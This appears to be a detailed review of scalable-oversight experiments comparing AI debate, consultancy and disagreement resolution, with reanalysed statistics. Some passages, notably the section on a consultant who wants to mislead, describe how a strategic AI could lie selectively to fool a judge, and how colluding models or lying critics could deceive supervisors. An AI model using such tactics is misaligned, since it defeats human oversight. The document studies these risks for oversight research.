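Roger argued that open consultancy could even beat debate when a judge's reactions are noisy. Suppose true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, by ε above a midpoint, while false ones are ε below it, and each argument's effect on the judge varies with a standard deviation of σ. If the two variations are independent and nobody can predict them, a debate judge who picks the more convincing argument is right with probability

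Φ(√2 × ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, the judge is right only 56% of the time. A trained open consultant always chooses the truth, because it cannot predict the noise and the truth is the better bet. Roger gave another example in which the answer depends on a long calculation. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then defend the result. A debater with an assigned answer has no use for a calculation that may support the other side.

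These arguments rely on assumptions that debate researchers dispute. In the noise example, Roger assumed that an argument is equally convincing with or without an opposing argument beside it, and he called his assumptions somewhat unrealistic. Akbir Khan, lead author on the study of persuasive debaters, objected that debate works because the judge compares arguments. He said he could argue plausibly both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A non-expert might accept either argument alone, but a debate judge has to choose between them. Khan also saw no guarantee that true answers are easier to defend in consultancy. Where they are not, he said, a deceptive consultant would lie at every opportunity.

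Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs, but thought experiments would have to show when this starts to matter. He gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY if researchers trained the expert by reinforcement learning. For GPQA, he gave 50% if the expert could reason before choosing.

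### One judge, two accuracies

If the judge's verdict is the final answer, as in Kenton and colleagues' version of open consultancy, a simple formula shows how much the comparison depends on the consultant. Let q be the share of questions on which the consultant defends the true answer. Then

accuracy = qc + (1 − q)(1 − d)

Suppose the judge accepts a true case 90% of the time (c = 0.9) and a false one 60% of the time (d = 0.6). An assigned consultant defends the truth half the time. Suppose an open consultant does so 85% of the time.

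| | Assigned consultant | Open consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a true case | 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% | 0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5% |
| Judge rejects a false case | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 0.15 × 0.4 = 6% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 82.5% |

The judge is equally good at telling true cases from false ones in both columns. It scores 17.5 points higher with open consultancy only because the open consultant is right more often. If the same judge scored 75% after a debate, debate would be 10 points better than assigned consultancy and 7.5 points worse than open.

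But a judge who accepted whatever the open consultant said would score 85%. In the example, the judge loses 8.5 points by rejecting true cases and gains 6 by rejecting false ones. To beat 85%, it would have to reject more than 57% of false cases. A score of 82.5% may look like successful supervision even though the judge has made the answers slightly less accurate.

One of the researchers behind the earlier debate experiments replied to Roger that they had used the even split to avoid this problem, since they wanted to measure how much information each method provides. The researcher thought it would be fairer to compare open consultancy with open debate.

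The even split is also justified if the judge's verdict is to be used as a reward. When q is one half, accuracy depends only on c − d, which is how much more often the judge believes a consultant who tells the truth than one who lies. Assigned accuracy therefore measures how much honesty raises the consultant's chance of reward. In the example, an accuracy of 65% means that honesty raises that chance by 30 percentage points. Open accuracy depends on how often the consultant happens to be right, so it can be high even when honesty raises the chance of reward by almost nothing.

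Roger agreed that assigned consultancy was useful for learning how to make debate work, but still argued that anyone looking for the best way to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative. He also agreed that a model trained through debate could choose its own answer and so share the benefits of open consultancy. Researchers kept using his baseline, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used open consultancy as its main comparison.

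### What happened in the open versions

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate without running any new sessions. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and treated its answer as its choice. For open consultancy, they kept the consultancies in which the model had defended that answer. For open debate, they reused the existing debates and labelled the debater defending that answer as having chosen it. The model's choice was right on 88% of questions with a hidden passage, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images.

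When the passage was hidden from them, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On text problems they could read in full, the weaker judges also did better in open consultancy. The strongest judge did about equally well in both formats on those problems and on images. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore disappeared or reversed once the consultant could defend its own answer.

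Kenton and colleagues reported that the judge was equally convinced by the open consultant whether or not its choice was correct. A reward from such a judge would reinforce the consultant's mistakes as strongly as its correct answers. In open debate, judges followed the model's choice less often. They were slightly less accurate when the choice was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong.

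The large improvement on wrong choices did not raise overall accuracy because wrong choices were rare, making up 16% of the model's choices on the visible text problems. To raise overall accuracy there, debate had to gain more than 5 points on wrong choices for every point it lost on right ones. With hidden passages, it had to gain more than 7. On these figures, someone who only wants the most accurate answers might reasonably prefer open consultancy. For training, Kenton and colleagues thought that noticing the stronger model's errors was perhaps the most important ability, and debate was better by that standard.

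The worked example assumed that the judge accepts 60% of false cases from both assigned and open consultants. But in the experiment, judges accepted false cases more often from open consultants, probably because a capable model chooses wrongly mainly on hard questions, where the judge is also more likely to be mistaken. If the judge in the example accepted 80% of the open consultant's false cases, its accuracy would fall from 82.5% to 79.5%.

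### A consultant who wants to mislead

Gemini 1.5 Pro's wrong choices were mistakes, since the experiment took the model's own answer as its choice. A supervisor also has to worry about a system that knows the right answer and argues for another, and the system's accuracy on ordinary tests doesn't show how often it would do this. Like Michael and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues randomly assigned the consultant's answer to simulate a worst case of RLHF. Making the consultant lie half of the time is a reasonable test for this purpose, even if current models are usually right when they choose for themselves.

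But accuracy could be lower than under random assignment, because a system that wanted to mislead would choose when to lie. Suppose the judge believes a true case 90% of the time on every question. It also believes a false case 90% of the time on half of the questions, but only 30% on the other half. The average for false cases is still 60%, so accuracy is still 65% when the consultant's side is assigned at random. A strategic consultant could lie on the first half and tell the truth on the second. The judge would then be right on 10% of the first half and 90% of the second, or 50% overall. The judge would believe the consultant 90% of the time on both halves, so training the consultant on the judge's verdicts would not discourage it from lying.

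Prompted consultants may also be worse liars than a system with its own reasons to deceive. Kenton and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, worried that honesty training makes models worse at arguing the dishonest side, and they suggested repeating the experiment with models trained only to be helpful.

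## Newer models on code, logic and science

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave little or no help to a judge who could read the whole problem. Elasky and Nakasako tested this again with newer models and reported mostly negative results in February 2026, in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*. In May, they and Naman Goyal reported gains of about 14 points for some pairs of models. For the May study, they changed the models, the tasks and the measure, and dropped the format that did worst in February.

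### When both debaters are wrong

In most earlier experiments, one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Elasky and Nakasako had the debaters write their own solutions, so both could be right or both wrong. The judge gave a separate verdict on each solution.

The tasks came from two collections with known answers. BigCodeBench+ contains programming tasks, and automatic tests check the code. ARC-AGI contains puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In one pairing, GPT-5-mini argued and the weaker GPT-5-nano judged. In the other, Qwen3-8B (an open model from Alibaba) argued and Qwen3-4B judged.

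Some debates had two proposers, each defending a solution, and others had one proposer and a critic. In the matching consultancies, the judge read the same number of solutions, but no model replied to another. In a third condition, the judge saw the solutions without any arguments. There were 16 comparisons between debate and consultancy, covering every combination of two collections, two model families, one or two proposers, and one speech or the best of four. Debate did worse in 11, tied in 4 and did better in 1. In six of the eight comparisons with two proposers, the judge was significantly less accurate after a debate than after a consultancy.

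In nearly every condition, judges were at least as accurate without the arguments as with them. Judges did better when they saw a stronger model's solution than when they solved the problem alone, but the arguments about that solution added no measurable benefit.

Elasky and Nakasako's explanation is that judges tend to endorse plausible arguments, and debate gives them more of these. In code debates between two GPT-5-mini proposers, the judge accepted 90% of wrong solutions, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw no arguments. The effect was largest when both solutions were wrong. In those cases, the judge's verdict was right only 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. Two confident debaters answering each other's objections apparently convinced the judge that one of them had to be right.

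That assumption was safe in the older experiments, where one debater always was right. A supervisor of real systems has no such guarantee.

Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave without any arguments, while consultancy with two proposers changed 4.6%. Of the changes after debate, 76% made the verdict worse, so even if all the others made it better, the net loss was 11 points.

A judge can have high accuracy despite this failure. Both GPT-5-mini proposers solved the programming task in 82% of rounds, so a judge who always accepted both solutions would have been right that often without detecting any errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a similar weakness in model judges of factual claims.

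Debate beat consultancy only on the puzzles, with GPT-5 models, one proposer and the best of four speeches. Selecting speeches raised accuracy after debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Elasky and Nakasako saw this as a tentative sign that training debaters might help. But selection only chose among speeches about a fixed solution, and training could also change the solution. On code with one proposer, selection helped consultancy about 2 points more than it helped debate.

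The debates also helped find flaws in the benchmark. When two models examined each other's code, their disagreements often exposed a faulty test or an unclear task. Of the 1,140 tasks in the original BigCodeBench, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous specifications. Correcting these raised the judges' measured accuracy by 20 to 25 points, more than most differences between debate and consultancy. An experiment on code can therefore reach the wrong conclusion because of errors in its answer key.

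### A proposer and a critic

For the second study, the team dropped debates with two proposers, because debaters judged only on their own solutions have no reason to engage with each other. They also replaced both task collections, because they still did not trust BigCodeBench's answer key and the newer models solved nearly all of the original ARC-AGI puzzles. The new tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 harder puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

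In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, every debate follows the same steps:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic, a copy of the same model, reads the solution, reasons about it, and declares that it agrees or disagrees.
3. Both give two further speeches, writing at the same time. Neither may change position.
4. The judge, a weaker model that can also see the problem, decides whether the solution is correct.

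The main comparison was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic. The team also ran debate and consultancy without the speeches in step 3. In that version of consultancy, the judge sees only the problem and the proposed solution, which is the closest of their conditions to the usual way of using a model to assign rewards.

The team did not use accuracy as their main measure, because the share of correct solutions differs between tasks and a judge who accepts everything can score well. They used macro-F1. For a class of answers, either the correct or the incorrect ones,

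F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of answers the judge rightly puts in the class, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number that belong there but that it puts in the other class. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who accepts all of them is 80% accurate. Its F1 is 0.89 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.44. A second judge accepts 68 of the correct answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. It is also 80% accurate, but its macro-F1 is higher because it rejects 12 of the wrong answers. Its F1 scores are 0.87 and 0.55, which average to 0.71.

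### Which pairs of models benefited

The table shows the share of problems each model solved alone and how much the judge's macro-F1 changed from consultancy to debate, in points (the team's term for hundredths).

| Task | Debater and critic | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | < 0.001 |
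| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | < 0.01 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | < 0.01 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 0.23 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 0.93 |

The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain which judges benefited. It was smallest for the first Qwen pairing, at 8.5 points, and almost the same for gpt-oss (a pair of open models from OpenAI), yet only the Qwen judge did better with debate.

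Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. The team published enough figures to reconstruct the verdicts for the first pairing, given here per 1,000 solutions.

| | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted, of 737 | 702 | 703 |
| Wrong solutions accepted, of 263 | 162 | 87 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 88% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

A gain of 14 points in macro-F1 is therefore a gain of about 8 points in accuracy. For the three successful pairings, the team reported that false positives (wrong solutions the judge accepted) fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. These figures seem to be percentages of all solutions. As a percentage of wrong solutions, false positives in the reconstructed example fell much further, from 62% to 33%.

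The team considered accepting a wrong solution worse than rejecting a correct one, because in training the first rewards the model for faulty work while the second only withholds a reward. Debate made judges accept wrong solutions less often, whereas in February it had made them do so more often.

When the team gave the first pairing's judge a simpler prompt, its score after consultancy rose, and debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The team considered the lower figure more reliable. The gpt-oss pairing showed no benefit from debate under either prompt, and the team did not retest the other three pairings with the simpler prompt. On code, adding a second independent consultant to match the extra computation a critic requires did not close the gap with debate.

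The later speeches made no measurable difference. For the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and reading only that message would have taken less computation. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from further rounds, but their judges read a case for each answer. Here the critic only assessed the answer on offer, for example by naming an input on which the program fails, and did not present a rival answer. The team cautioned that speeches that change no verdicts might still be useful in training.

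### The gap between critic and judge

The team proposed two conditions to explain why debate helped three judges but not the other two. First, the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the solution. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims, not just summarize them.

The first condition concerns how well models assess solutions, as opposed to how well they write them. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems and correctly assessed 76% to 91% of their solutions, and every debater was more accurate at assessing than at solving. The team had thought this difference might predict how much debate helps, but it was large for all five pairings. A positive difference is not very surprising, because a model that accepted all of its own solutions would assess them exactly as accurately as it had solved the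 problems, and even slight skill at finding errors would raise its accuracy above that.

The gap between the critic's score and the judge's own did match the results. For the gpt-oss pairing, the critic's macro-F1 was slightly below the judge's, and for the weaker Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points above, so these judges had little or nothing to gain from the critiques. In the three successful pairings, the critic scored clearly higher than the judge did alone, and the judge's score after reading the critique was within 3 points of the critic's.

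For the second condition, the team checked transcripts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so.

| Debater and judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 82% | 31% |
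| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 67% | 53% |

The smaller gpt-oss model usually checked a solution when only its author defended it, but mostly stopped checking once a critic had given an opinion. It checked even less often, 16% of the time, without the later speeches.

These data can't settle whether both conditions are necessary, because they held together in three pairings and failed together in two. A better critic might help even a judge who never checks anything, since the judge could copy the critic's opinion. The team's later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, suggests that something like this happened even where debate helped. On code, the stronger Qwen judge's recall (the share of a class that it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop probably reflects harder problems, since critics are more often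 wrong on those. Still, the team concluded that the judge was probably just approving the critic's opinion much of the time, despite instructions to check the solution for itself.

If so, the judge is only as reliable as the critic. It may also share the critic's blind spots, because the team always took both from the same model family. After a reader pointed this out, the team said it would test critics and judges from different families. It expected shared blind spots to matter more than any advantage models from the same family have in interpreting each other's output.

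The team called their explanation a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairings. Even a characteristic unrelated to debate has a 1 in 10 chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two. The team considered several characteristics, so finding one that fits is weak evidence. They recommended that anyone who wants to use debate to assign rewards first measure the gap between critic and judge on their own tasks, which is also the natural way to test the hypothesis.

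### The update with mathematics

In June, the team rewrote the post and added three pairings on olympiad-style mathematics problems. They wrote that debate helped in "five of eight pairings" and had no effect on "the other two". The post's table shows no significant benefit in three of its eight rows (the two earlier failures on code and the weaker Qwen pairing on mathematics). The eight rows cover only five different pairs of models, since three pairs appear once for code and again for mathematics.

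| Mathematics | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy gain over consultancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) |

The first three columns of figures are macro-F1 scores, and the last is in percentage points. In all three pairings, the judge did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution than after reading the solution alone. The team reviewed transcripts and found that a long one-sided defence often led the judge to agree with a wrong solution.

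For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6 points of macro-F1 but did no better than showing the judge the solution without any speeches. The critic seems only to have undone the harm caused by the proposer's speeches. For the weaker Qwen pairing, debate was 5 points worse than the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, debate had a clear advantage in only four of the eight cases: both pairings on logic, and the stronger Qwen pairing on both code and mathematics.

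The simpler standard is the relevant one for someone assigning rewards, who doesn't have to let the proposer defend its work. The stronger Qwen judge scored highest on mathematics, at 0.709, with the critic's first message and no later speeches. The May paper's practical recommendation, to get one critique and stop, is better supported than the general claim that debate beats consultancy.

### Is a critic who may agree an opponent?

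In the comments below the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections. The first was that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject about equally often, even if they are guessing. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random has only 0.40. Consultancy makes judges accept more solutions, so debate might look better without improving their judgement.

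The team accepted that this could happen and calculated the size of the effect. For the stronger Qwen pairing on code, random verdicts with the same acceptance rates would have given debate an advantage of 1.1 points, far below the measured 14. The team also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions accepted minus the share of wrong solutions accepted. J is 0 for a judge that guesses, whatever its acceptance rate. Debate still had a significant advantage in the same five cases, and accuracy also rose in all of them. But the size of the benefit depends on the measure. On mathematics, the stronger Qwen judge gained 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 in accuracy.

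The researcher's other, more basic objection was that a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary. The researcher called the arrangement "just" a "scaffolded grader", meaning a model that marks answers with some assistance, and argued that research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial case.

The team agreed that their debate was not adversarial. At Kenton's suggestion, they had let the critic choose, because open consultancy also lets the consultant choose and they wanted a fair comparison. They planned to train models both in their game and in the traditional zero-sum one. In their game, the debaters would receive opposite rewards when they disagreed, nothing when they agreed on a correct solution, and a penalty each when they agreed on a wrong one.

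Such a reward would bring back some of the conflict. Suppose all rewards and penalties have size 1, the judge's verdicts are correct, and the critic thinks the solution is wrong with probability w. The average reward is w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1 for disagreeing and −w for agreeing. The critic therefore does better by objecting whenever w is greater than one third, even if it thinks the solution is probably right. The May experiment used no such reward, and its critics were prompted models giving their own opinion.

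The experiment included no lying critics, which limits what its positive result can support. Irving and colleagues proposed debate partly for systems that might lie, and a lying critic could approve a wrong solution or attack a correct one. The Qwen judge's low recall when its critic was mistaken is a reason to worry about such critics. The team did show that an honest second opinion from a stronger model can help a weaker judge find errors on tasks with checkable answers. They had not tested whether this holds for research proposals or essays, where an objection may be much harder to check.

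### Resolving a disagreement together

Other groups also looked for the limits of debate in 2026. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studied free-form debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposed replacing debate with a procedure based on human mediation.

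In their procedure, two expert models start with different answers to a question. At each turn, each expert reads the other's argument, looks for the crux (the specific premise or step on which they disagree), and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and gives the final answer. In the debates used for comparison, the experts also have five turns but cannot change their answers. The judge can read the question in both cases.

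Jiang and colleagues tested two pairs of expert models on difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines. One pair was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was the open models GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. They kept the 620 cases in which the two experts in a pair disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

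| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| More accurate expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and questions, and the difference was statistically significant in 8. After a debate, judges were right about half of the time, roughly what they would have achieved by guessing between the experts' two answers. They did better when they read both experts' arguments without any exchange, so the adversarial exchange apparently confused them.

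The success of disagreement resolution is little evidence of how well the judges performed. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases for both pairs, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues examined, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The judge therefore did little supervising, and its accuracy was almost entirely the experts' own accuracy after talking to each other. Most of its mistakes must have come from what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which the expert with the right answer gives it up and both settle on the wrong one.

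The simpler rule of always taking the more accurate expert's answer, Claude's in the first pair and Kimi's in the second, would have done slightly better on average than disagreement resolution, with 64.6% accuracy compared with 62.1%. A supervisor could usually find out from ordinary tests which model is more accurate. Disagreement resolution beat this rule by 2.7 points for GLM and Kimi, but was 7.9 points worse for GPT-4o and Claude. GPT-4o changed its answer in most of the exchanges, and when Claude did worse on the hardest questions, the pair's accuracy fell too.

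Jiang and colleagues assumed that the experts follow instructions and reason honestly, and they acknowledged that neither procedure protects against experts who do not. If a judge accepts nearly every consensus, two models that agreed to deceive it would almost always succeed, whereas debate gives one of them a reason to expose the other.

They also compared judges of different ability, adding GPT-4 as a stronger judge. For each collection, they ranked the three judges by their accuracy without help. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges and lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. These figures come only from the 367 questions on which GPT-4o and Claude disagreed. If the conditions are treated as independent, each difference has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so all three could be due to chance.

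Some reversal would be unsurprising, though. If the judge almost always accepts what the experts agree on, its own ability has little effect on the result. After a debate, it has to choose between two arguments, and a better judge should choose better. The gain from letting the experts settle the matter between themselves therefore shrinks as the judge becomes more able.

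## Human judges with prior beliefs

Most experiments with hidden passages used questions on which the judge had no opinion. A person supervising an AI system on medicine or public policy will often lean towards an answer before hearing any argument, and may then favour the side that agrees with them. Three research groups published studies of such judges in 2025 and 2026. Two measured what people believed about the subject, and the third studied people who already had reason to trust the AI system they were checking.

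### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. One was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking aerosols that carry bacteria and viruses. From a collection of claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, the team kept 121 for which both answers seemed plausible and a person's existing beliefs might affect the verdict.

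The researchers chose 68 judges from a survey of 650 people. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, who argued for a randomly assigned answer. Debate and consultancy sessions both had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. Only the debaters and the consultant could read the sources, which included both reliable articles and misinformation so that the false side also had something to cite. Judges gave a verdict before and after each session.

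| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions. If the sessions are treated as independent, debate's 10-point lead has a 95% interval of about 4 to 16 points.

The paper's abstract reports that debate helped mainstream judges most, improving their accuracy by 15.2 points, compared with 4.7 for sceptics. These figures measure how much more accurate judges were after debate than after consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. For sceptics, debate's lead over consultancy could easily be due to chance. The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.2 for this lead,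 while the caption of the main chart gives one below 0.01. The value in the text must be closer to the truth, because a difference of 4.7 points between groups of about 220 sessions has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

Consultants were persuasive whether or not they were right. The published counts imply that judges ended up agreeing with 84% of truthful consultants and 63% of lying ones. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge switched to the wrong answer in 51% of sessions.

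The team also compared judges' confidence with their accuracy, using the Brier score. The score is the average of (p − x)², where p is the probability the judge gives to an answer and x is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. As in Michael and colleagues' study, judges in consultancy, who heard a single adviser, would have scored better by always saying 50%.

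The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness, because Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges to the two formats at random. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the team then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They started only about 2 points more accurate, but a first verdict reflects what a judge knows about the claim, not how well the judge weighs arguments. Comparing only the 51 judges who did both would remove the effect of selection but not of practice. The 7-point rise during the debates does not depend on the consultancy sessions, so it is better evidence than the 10-point lead.

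### Models with borrowed beliefs

Rahman and colleagues also tried language models as judges. They gave GPT-4o each human participant's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs and told it to judge as that person.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

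The team suggested that models with human-like personas might be useful supervisors, but the personas did not make the model judge more like the people they described. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge on 67.9% of verdicts without a persona and on 66.1% with one. Two judges who are both usually right will inevitably agree on some verdicts. With a persona, the two judges' accuracies were 78% and 70%, so they would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims if their errors were unrelated. Without a persona, they would agree on 58%. By this measure, the persona halved the agreement that accuracy alone would not explain, from 10 percentage points to 5. The persona raised accuracy for some other reason, which the experiment does not identify. It is therefore doubtful that such a model can stand in for a biased person in a test of debate.

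### Ten little-known technologies

Many people have firm opinions about COVID-19. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues instead chose ten subjects that most people understand only vaguely, such as quantum computers, images of black holes and mirror molecules (mirror-image versions of the molecules found in living things). For each subject, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In a pair about supersonic aircraft, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because such flights were not viable.

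Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example about whether humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft. The team called those who chose correctly "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept the two groups roughly equal in size. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued in both formats, in three turns of up to 100 words. Nobody judged more than one session, so practice could not affect the results as it could in the COVID-19 study.

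The team recruited through an online platform and reported 507 participants in five experiments. In two of these, participants discussed the debate after reading it, and the table gives their answers from before the discussion.

| Condition | Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
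| Debate, then a different question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The last two columns count people who changed their answer. These numbers, and the number of judges in the last two rows, are calculated from the published percentages. The rows add up to 493 people, 14 fewer than the reported total.

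The main result is the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% in the second row. Carro and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests they ran. Without the correction, 19 changes for the better and 4 for the worse would give a p-value of about 0.003. Something clearly made these judges' answers more accurate.

### Starting below chance

After the debate, the judges were 57.6% accurate, but with 92 people the 95% interval runs from 48% to 68%, so they did not do significantly better than chance. Their improvement was significant only because they started so low.

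If more than half of the judges start out wrong, even random changes of mind will correct more answers than they spoil, so a before-and-after comparison exaggerates the benefit of debate. In this experiment, 54 judges started wrong and 38 right, and a quarter of them changed their answer. If the debate had been uninformative, and right and wrong judges had been equally likely to change, accuracy would still have risen by about 4 points. It rose by 16 because 35% of the judges who were wrong changed their answer, compared with only 11% of those who were right. That difference is unlikely to be chance, so the debate did inform the judges, though by less than the 16-point rise suggests.

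The low starting accuracy was probably partly bad luck. Erroneous judges in this condition were right about the specific statement 20% of the time before the debate, compared with 33% in the other four conditions. After the debate they reached 44%, still below chance.

The two discussion conditions help with this problem because their participants read the same kind of debate and answered again before talking to anyone. Adding them to the main condition gives 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5%, almost exactly chance, to 58.6% (interval 53% to 64%). This gain of about 10 points is a better estimate of what debate did for people in this study than the 16 points in the abstract.

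### Was debate better than consultancy?

The paper's first conclusion about human judges is that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. This rests on two separate tests, one significant and one not. Carro and colleagues did not report a direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges, and the difference between a significant and a non-significant result need not itself be significant.

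Based on the published figures, final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, with an interval from −6 to 24. With the larger group of 324 debate judges, the difference was 9.9 points, with an interval from −2 to 22. The intervals are wide mainly because the consultancy group had only 80 people. The result for the main condition is stronger when comparing improvements in accuracy. Debate judges gained about 19 points more than consultancy judges, with an interval from 2 to 36, but they also started 10 points lower, which accounts for some of the difference. The results favour debate but don't establish that it beats consultancy.

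Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy fell slightly. After debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

Debaters defending a false specific statement had to argue consistently from the false general one, which may have made their side easier to expose. In the published debate about American policy, one side points out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other has to insist that nobody had achieved reliable commercial supersonic flight. Without the rule, a debater could have accepted that Concorde existed and lied only about the policy. The team introduced the rule to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording, which is one of the tactics dishonest debaters used to win OpenAI's physics debates. Consultants had to follow the same rule, but they had no opponent to bring up Concorde.

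The team wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. One of the general truths is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which a well-informed judge might dispute.

### Does the benefit transfer?

In the third condition, people read a debate on one statement, then answered a question about another statement on the same subject. Someone who had read about the American ban might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had convinced them that supersonic airliners existed, they should have been able to work out the answer.

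Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The second figure was not significantly different from chance (corrected p = 1.0). The team nevertheless concluded that the benefit of debate "transfers across related subtopics", because accuracy was almost the same as in the main debate condition.

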